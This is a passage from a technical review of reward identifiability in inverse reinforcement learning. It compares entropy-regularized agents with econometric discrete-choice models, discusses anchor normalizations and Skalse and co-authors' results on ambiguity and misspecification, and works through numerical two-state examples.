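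One is the reward that changes the fewest times. Their algorithm starts at the deadline and works backwards, extending an interval until no constant reward fits it and then starting a new one. Each check is a system of linear equations, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time, and they prove that no fitting reward has fewer changes. The proof relies on the fact that the values at the end of an interval do not affect whether some constant reward fits inside it. (Their printed argument adjusts the reward only at the interval's last step, which would stop it being constant. Adding the same shaping term at every step of the interval gives the result.)

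Cao, Cohen and Szpruch tested this on a grid of 25 squares with 50 time steps and a reward that changed five times. The algorithm found all five changes when given either the exact policy or 8 million recorded trajectories. With 1 million trajectories it found an average of 3.5 changes, and with 200,000 only about one.

The other kind of simple reward combines as few features as possible, with weights that vary over time. The observer does not need to know the features in advance. Shehab and colleagues arrange the rewards for all time steps as the columns of a matrix and use a convex approximation to look for a matrix of low rank. In a grid where the agent's interest in a home square and a water square drifted over time, they recovered both features. In grids with new obstacles, the recovered reward gave behaviour that was nearly optimal and better than that from two earlier IRL methods.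 In both experiments the true reward had the structure that the method assumes, so the results give little evidence about how often real rewards are this simple.

### The same model in econometrics

Econometricians have worked on this problem since the 1980s. In their dynamic discrete choice models, a forward-looking agent chooses among a few options, and each option gives a reward of f(s,a) plus a random shock ε(a) that only the agent sees. The agent always takes the option that is best for it at that moment, but its choices look random to the analyst.

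In 1987 John Rust used such a model to study when to replace bus engines. He assumed that the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, also known as the type 1 extreme value distribution. Apart from a constant that sets the mean to zero, the probability that Q(s,a) + ε(a) is below x is then exp(−exp(−(x − Q(s,a))/λ)), where λ is the scale of the shocks. Multiplying over the actions gives the probability that even the best option is below x:

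exp(−exp(−x/λ) Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)).

This is another Gumbel distribution, with mean λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), which is the value function of the entropy-regularized agent. The probability that action a is best is its softmax probability. When the agent takes action a, the shock averages −λ log π(a|s), because the agent tends to take an unlikely action only when its shock is large. Averaged over actions, the shock is λ times the entropy, which matches the entropy bonus.

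Kang proves that the two models imply the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, so no one can tell them apart by observing states and actions. Rawat and Rust (the same John Rust) prefer the econometric interpretation because they see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own choices.

### Fixing the payoff of one action

Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 how to calculate differences in value between actions from choice probabilities, as equation (1) does. To recover the payoffs themselves, econometricians usually also assume that they know the payoff of one action in every state. In Rust's bus model, this anchor action is replacing the engine.

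Suppose the anchor action a₀ always pays zero. Setting f(s,a₀) = 0 in equation (1) gives λ log π(a₀|s) = γE[v(s')] − v(s). If T₀ is the transition matrix under a₀, then

v = −λ(I − γT₀)⁻¹ log π(a₀|·).  (7)

The inverse exists because γ < 1. Equation (2) then gives the whole reward, with no free constant. By (7), a state is valuable if the agent rarely takes the anchor action there or in the states that action leads to.

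The formula simplifies to v(s) = −λ log π(a₀|s) when the anchor action ends the process, because the future is then worth zero. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialized-fiction readers by Lee and co-authors, in which the anchor action is to stop reading. If readers quit at some episode 10% of the time, the option to continue is worth 2.3λ to them, and if they quit half the time, it is worth 0.69λ. A zero payoff is plausible because someone who stops reading neither pays for nor enjoys any more episodes.

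### What the 2021 paper added

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, derived exactly how far choices fail to identify payoffs. As Kang explains, they proved that any two payoff functions that produce the same choice probabilities differ by a shaping term, and that once the payoff of one action is fixed, the choice probabilities determine the rest.

In the NeurIPS version, Cao and colleagues call this result similar to their own. They add that Corollary 2 addresses a concern of Magnac and Thesmar's by showing that a constant reward and a finite horizon can be enough for identification. Neither remark appears in the corresponding places in their preprint dated November 2021.

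"Similar" understates the connection. With Gumbel shocks the two models are the same, so econometricians had in substance described the set of rewards that fit the behaviour 19 years earlier. For that part, the 2021 paper mainly contributed a short, self-contained proof for entropy-regularized agents. Its theorem on pairs of environments and its exact conditions for state-only rewards and for deadlines look more original. Rawat and Rust divide the credit similarly, citing the older literature for the ambiguity and the 2021 paper for resolving it with two environments.

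### Which forecasts survive a wrong anchor

Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalization and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both have a point. Equation (7) has a solution for every policy that gives each action positive probability, so data from that environment can never contradict the assumption. But the assumption could still be wrong, and it does affect forecasts.

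In the two-state world, suppose an analyst sets the reward for staying to zero in both states. Since the agent chooses evenly between staying and moving, equation (7) gives v = 0.693/0.1 = 6.93 in both states, so the reward for moving is also zero. The analyst has recovered the flat reward plus a constant, and predicts that an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 will head to A half the time. If the true reward is the tilted one, that agent will head to A 40% of the time.

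The analyst's assumption was only slightly wrong. Under the tilted reward, the reward for staying at A is 0.1 higher than for staying at B. But an agent that stayed forever would receive that difference at every step, for a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, which is the whole gap between v(A) and v(B). In general, an error in the reward assumed for the anchor can produce an error in v up to 1/(1 − γ) times as large.

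A wrong anchor changes the estimated reward by a shaping term. This does not affect forecasts of an intervention that adds a known amount to some payoffs and leaves the transitions and the discount factor unchanged. If the agent receives an extra 0.5 each time it stays at B, it will stay there 69% of the time under both the zero reward and the tilted reward, and this makes it better off by the same amount under each. Forecasts for a percentage change can differ. Cutting the payoff for moving by 10% has no effect under the zero reward but changes behaviour under the tilted one.

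Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki examined this problem in 2014 for firms that enter and leave a market. Analysts cannot separate the cost of entering, the fixed cost of operating and the scrap value of a firm that closes from records of entry and exit, so they often set one of these to zero. Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues studied the general question in 2021 and concluded, as quoted by Rawat and Rust, that forecasts of behaviour and welfare can be sensitive to such assumptions, although important classes of forecasts are robust.

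When the transitions or the discount factor change, the matrix that Rolland and co-authors used for pairs of environments can test whether a wrong anchor would affect the forecast. Here the pair is the observed environment and the new one. If the matrix has rank n, the lowest possible, the two environments have the same shaping terms, and a wrong anchor doesn't affect the forecast. If the rank is 2n − 1, the forecast is correct only if the anchor's payoff is right up to a constant.

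## How Skalse and co-authors extended the result

Whether a wrong anchor matters depends on what the analyst wants to forecast. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) develop a general theory of this dependence. For each kind of data about a reward, they work out which rewards would produce the same data, and for which uses the differences between those rewards don't matter. They also let the reward depend on the state that follows an action, which creates a problem for the theorem on pairs of environments.

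### What they took from the 2021 paper

Skalse and co-authors cite Cao and colleagues for a partial account of the ambiguity in expert behaviour and the observation that behaviour from several tasks leaves less ambiguity than behaviour from one. They say they extend the earlier accounts to more kinds of agent, more general rewards and arbitrary random transitions. Allowing random transitions is an advance on Kim, Garg and colleagues, who covered deterministic problems, but Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues' paper already allowed any transition probabilities.

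The 2021 paper laid a foundation by settling the central special case first, but Skalse and co-authors use none of its results in their proofs. For entropy-regularized agents, they start from the fact that a reward determines Q(s,a) uniquely. The softmax rule gives the same policy for two sets of Q-values only if, in each state, they differ by the same amount for every action. When Skalse and co-authors work back from Q to the reward, that difference becomes a shaping term.

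### When ambiguity is harmless

Let D(R) be the data that an observer would collect, given unlimited time, if R were the true reward. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are in the same class if D(R₁) = D(R₂), because the observer cannot distinguish them from the data. Let U(R) be whatever the observer wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if U(R₁) = U(R₂) whenever D(R₁) = D(R₂), in which case Skalse and colleagues say that the use tolerates the ambiguity of the data.

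Skalse and co-authors also prove that if neither of two data sources is at least as informative as the other, combining them leaves strictly less ambiguity than either leaves alone. This often applies to policies from two environments. The result guarantees only that the ambiguity shrinks, whereas Theorem 2 of the 2021 paper gives a condition under which the reward is determined up to a constant.

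Their Theorem 3.3 shows that the policy of an entropy-regularized agent determines R(s,a,s') up to potential shaping and an operation they call S'-redistribution. The same is true of a *Boltzmann-rational* agent, which also chooses actions by the softmax rule but values the future as if it will always take the best action from the next step on. Neither operation changes how any two policies compare in the environment where the observer watched the agent. An observer who only wants the best policy for that environment can therefore use any reward that fits the agent's policy.

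### Rewards that depend on the next state

S'-redistribution changes R(s,a,s') across next states but keeps its expected value the same for each state and action. Suppose an action leads to state x or state y with probability one half each. One reward gives 1 for reaching x and 0 for reaching y, and another gives 0 for x and 1 for y. Both average 0.5, so they produce the same behaviour. If the action later always leads to x, the first reward gives 1 and the second gives 0.

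If R ignores s', Theorem 3.3 reduces to Theorem 1 of the 2021 paper, though the reduction takes some care. In their Appendix E, Skalse and co-authors restrict each of the two operations separately to rewards of this kind. This rules out redistribution and leaves only the shaping terms that don't vary with s'. When transitions are random, those terms may all be constants, which allows far less freedom than the n free numbers in Theorem 1.

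Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supply the missing step. They shape the reward with any potential function Φ, then redistribute it by replacing γΦ(s') with its average over next states, γE[Φ(s')]. The resulting reward depends only on s and a, and every reward in Theorem 1 can be obtained this way.

Redistribution can make expected rewards arbitrarily wrong in a new environment. We can choose any number for each state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues states that some redistribution of the true reward fits the original behaviour perfectly and has exactly those numbers as its expected rewards in the new environment. The proof uses the fact that two different probability distributions are linearly independent as vectors, so one can choose the reward's average under each separately.

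The change in the environment can be tiny, but the rewards may have to be very large. If the probability of x rises from 0.50 to 0.51, rewards of 4,975.5 for x and −4,974.5 for y average 0.5 before the change and 100 after it. The theorem assumes no bound on rewards, but an observer who knows that they all lie between −1 and 1 can rule out such rewards, because the average then moves by at most 0.02.

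### The trouble for the two-environment theorem

Cao and colleagues remark that rewards depending on the next state add no generality "for a fixed MDP", since one can replace R(s,a,s') with its average, f(s,a). That is correct, but Theorem 2 involves two MDPs. If their transitions differ, the same R can have different averages, which would violate the theorem's assumption that both agents have the same f(s,a). If only the discount factors differ, the assumption holds.

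In the two-state world, suppose the tilted reward pays the agent according to where it goes, whichever action takes it there. When the door out of A jams, both actions at A lead back to A and pay −0.593, so the agent chooses evenly between them. It also chooses evenly at B, as before, because A is still worth 1 and B is still worth 0.

An observer who applies Theorem 2 to the working door and the jammed door will take the even odds at A to mean that the immediate rewards are equal, and will infer the flat reward. The pair is value-distinguishing and nothing in the data contradicts the inference, but the inferred reward is wrong, and so are the predictions it gives for a less patient agent.

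Comparing discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 recovers the correct averages for the working door. But an observer who treats these averages as payoffs for the actions themselves will predict that the agent picks "move" 71% of the time once the door jams, when it actually chooses each action equally often.

More environments help, but the observer needs many. With n states and k actions, R has n²k entries if any state can follow any other. If the environments share a discount factor, n degrees of freedom in R cannot be recovered, because shaping R(s,a,s') leaves the policy unchanged under any transitions. Each policy supplies n(k − 1) numbers, so recovering the other n²k − n takes more than n environments.

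One reply is that any such task can be rewritten with extra states. After taking action a in state s, the agent passes through a state that records s, a and s', and receives its reward there. The reward then no longer depends on the next state. Skalse and colleagues accept this as a way to describe a task, but they point out that an observer may have no data about the extra states.

The rewriting doesn't make Theorem 2 applicable either. The agent has no real choice in the n²k added states, so each of them contributes only one equation to condition (4). The system has at most n²k + nk distinct equations in 2(n²k + n) unknowns, too few for the pair to be value-distinguishing.

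Comparisons between short fragments of behaviour avoid the problem. Suppose the log-odds that a person prefers one fragment to another are proportional to the difference in their total reward. Skalse and co-authors show that comparing a single transition with an empty fragment then reveals the reward for that transition. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the person prefers reaching x to the empty fragment 73% of the time under the first reward in the example above, and 50% of the time under the second.

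The noise in the judge's choices helps identify the reward, as the randomness produced by the entropy bonus does. A perfectly consistent judge reveals only the order of the fragments, and in some environments with random transitions that order is not enough to find the best policy.

### When the model of behaviour is wrong

The results so far assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into choices. Nobody knows this about people, so Skalse and Abate ask how wrong an assumed model can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. In their framework, the observer sees unlimited data from an agent whose rule differs from the assumed model, and infers a reward that would produce the same data under that model. The model is robust to the agent's rule if the inferred reward is always equivalent to the true one.

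Skalse and co-authors use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. They prove that two rewards meet the stricter standard exactly when they differ by shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if the ranking must be right | Errors it tolerates if only the optimal policies must be right |
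|---|---|---|
| Entropy-regularized | A wrong λ only | Some others, with no simple description |
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong λ only | Any rule that gives every action some probability and makes the optimal actions the most likely |
| Always optimal | None: the ranking is usually out of reach even if the model is correct | None |

Mistaking one kind of softmax agent for the other can by itself lead an observer to infer the wrong best action. In the two-state world, for example, a Boltzmann-rational agent with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 might receive a reward of 0 for staying in either state, −0.2 for moving out of A, and −2.2 for moving out of B. Staying is optimal in both states, and the agent stays 55% of the time at A and 90% of the time at B.

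An observer who assumes entropy regularization can fit this behaviour with the reward log π(a|s), which is −0.60 for staying at A, −0.80 for leaving A and −0.11 for staying at B. Under this reward, staying at A forever is worth −6.0, while moving to B and staying there is worth −1.7, so the observer wrongly concludes that leaving A is best. This happens because the observer assumes the agent values the randomness of its nearly even choice at A, and infers a lower reward there to compensate.

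None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, by either standard. (For the discount factor, this requires that the agent's actions affect where it goes.) By equation (2), an observer who uses γ' when the true discount factor is γ infers a reward that fits the behaviour under γ, plus an extra term, (γ − γ')E[v(s')]. This term rewards the agent for reaching states to which the observer assigns a high v. It is small if γ' is close to γ and v is moderate, but the behaviour does not limit v. If the agent in the two-state world chooses evenly with γ = 0.9, an observer who assumes 0.89 can set v(A) = 1,000 and v(B) = 0. The inferred reward then includes an extra 10 for each arrival at A, although the agent is indifferent between all plans.

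In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a reward with similar optimal policies. In a follow-up presented at ICLR in 2024, they measured the distance between rewards instead of requiring exact equivalence, and found that even mild errors in the discount factor or the transitions can cause very large errors in the reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024) brought these results together in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. To measure the distance between two rewards, they remove the parts that shaping and redistribution can alter, scale what is left of each to length one, and halve the distance between the two scaled rewards. A small distance guarantees that optimizing one reward loses little of the other, and a large distance guarantees that it can lose a lot. At the largest possible distance, 1, the two rewards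 rank all policies in opposite orders.

They prove that after any change to the transitions or the discount factor, however small, some pairs of rewards that fit a given policy have a distance of 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, in the new environment. Like Theorem 4.2, this result allows rewards of any size, so it describes the worst case.

Skalse and co-authors say they go beyond Cao and colleagues by covering optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents, letting the reward depend on the next state, and treating ambiguity and wrong models in one framework. They agree that dependence on the next state adds nothing when there is only one set of transitions, but they include it because some of their theorems compare several sets.

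Knowing something about the reward in advance can make the negative results less severe. For example, Skalse and Abate say that if the reward is nonzero for only one transition, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. This is true when transitions are deterministic. But if the agent must choose between a short route that may fail and a long one that is certain to succeed, the optimal choice still depends on the discount factor.

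### People who do not discount exponentially

All of these models assume that the agent discounts by the same factor at every step. Much behavioural research suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, in which the first few days of delay matter most. If a reward t days away has weight 1/(1 + t), a person prefers 10 today to 15 tomorrow (a weighted value of 10 against 7.5), but prefers 15 in six days to 10 in five (2.14 against 1.67).

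In a 2025 AAAI paper, Skalse and Abate extended the analysis of ambiguity to agents with non-exponential discounting. They showed that IRL generally cannot recover enough information about such an agent's reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

This is probably because a policy that depends only on the current state still leaves n of the reward's numbers free, but they amount to harmless shaping only if the discount factor is constant. With any other discounting, shaping terms generally don't cancel along a path, so the free numbers can change which plans are better. For someone trying to infer human preferences, this is worse than the problem of transfer, because it arises even when the environment hasn't changed.

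### Averaging over the rewards that fit

An observer who can't determine the reward may still have to act on it. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose using an average, or *centroid*, of the rewards that fit the behaviour. They consider this a compromise between picking any one of these rewards, which is too optimistic, and guarding against the worst one, which can be too cautious. A plan's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so in any new environment the plan with the smallest average loss is the best plan for the centroid.

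The centroid depends on how the observer weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can favour some policies over others before the observer has seen any behaviour. They instead give equal weight to all rewards for which v(s) and Q(s,a) − v(s) stay within fixed bounds. This treats policies equally in the original environment, though not necessarily in a new one.

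For an entropy-regularized agent, the centroid is log π(a|s), up to scale, which is the "myopic" reward of the maximum-entropy methods. By Theorem 1, the rewards that fit the behaviour are linear in v. The bounds on v are symmetric around zero, so v averages to zero, leaving only the log π(a|s) term.

An observer can estimate this centroid from recorded behaviour alone, without knowing the transitions, γ or λ. The number of trajectories needed for an error of at most ε grows as 1/ε². The centroid and the true reward differ only by shaping and scale, so the same plan is best for both in the original environment.

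In a new environment, the centroid favours repeating the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested this on a 10 × 10 grid by reversing the controls, so that "left" moved the agent right. An agent planning with the centroid tried to repeat the actions the expert had taken in each square. That makes sense if the expert valued the actions themselves, but not if it took them to get somewhere.

In the two-state world, the centroid is the flat reward, under which all plans are equally good. Suppose the true reward is the tilted one, with payoffs attached to the actions, and the door out of A jams. An agent that starts at B and plans with the centroid might stay there forever and earn a total discounted reward of −6.93. It would earn 1.17 if it went to A and chose "move" there every time.
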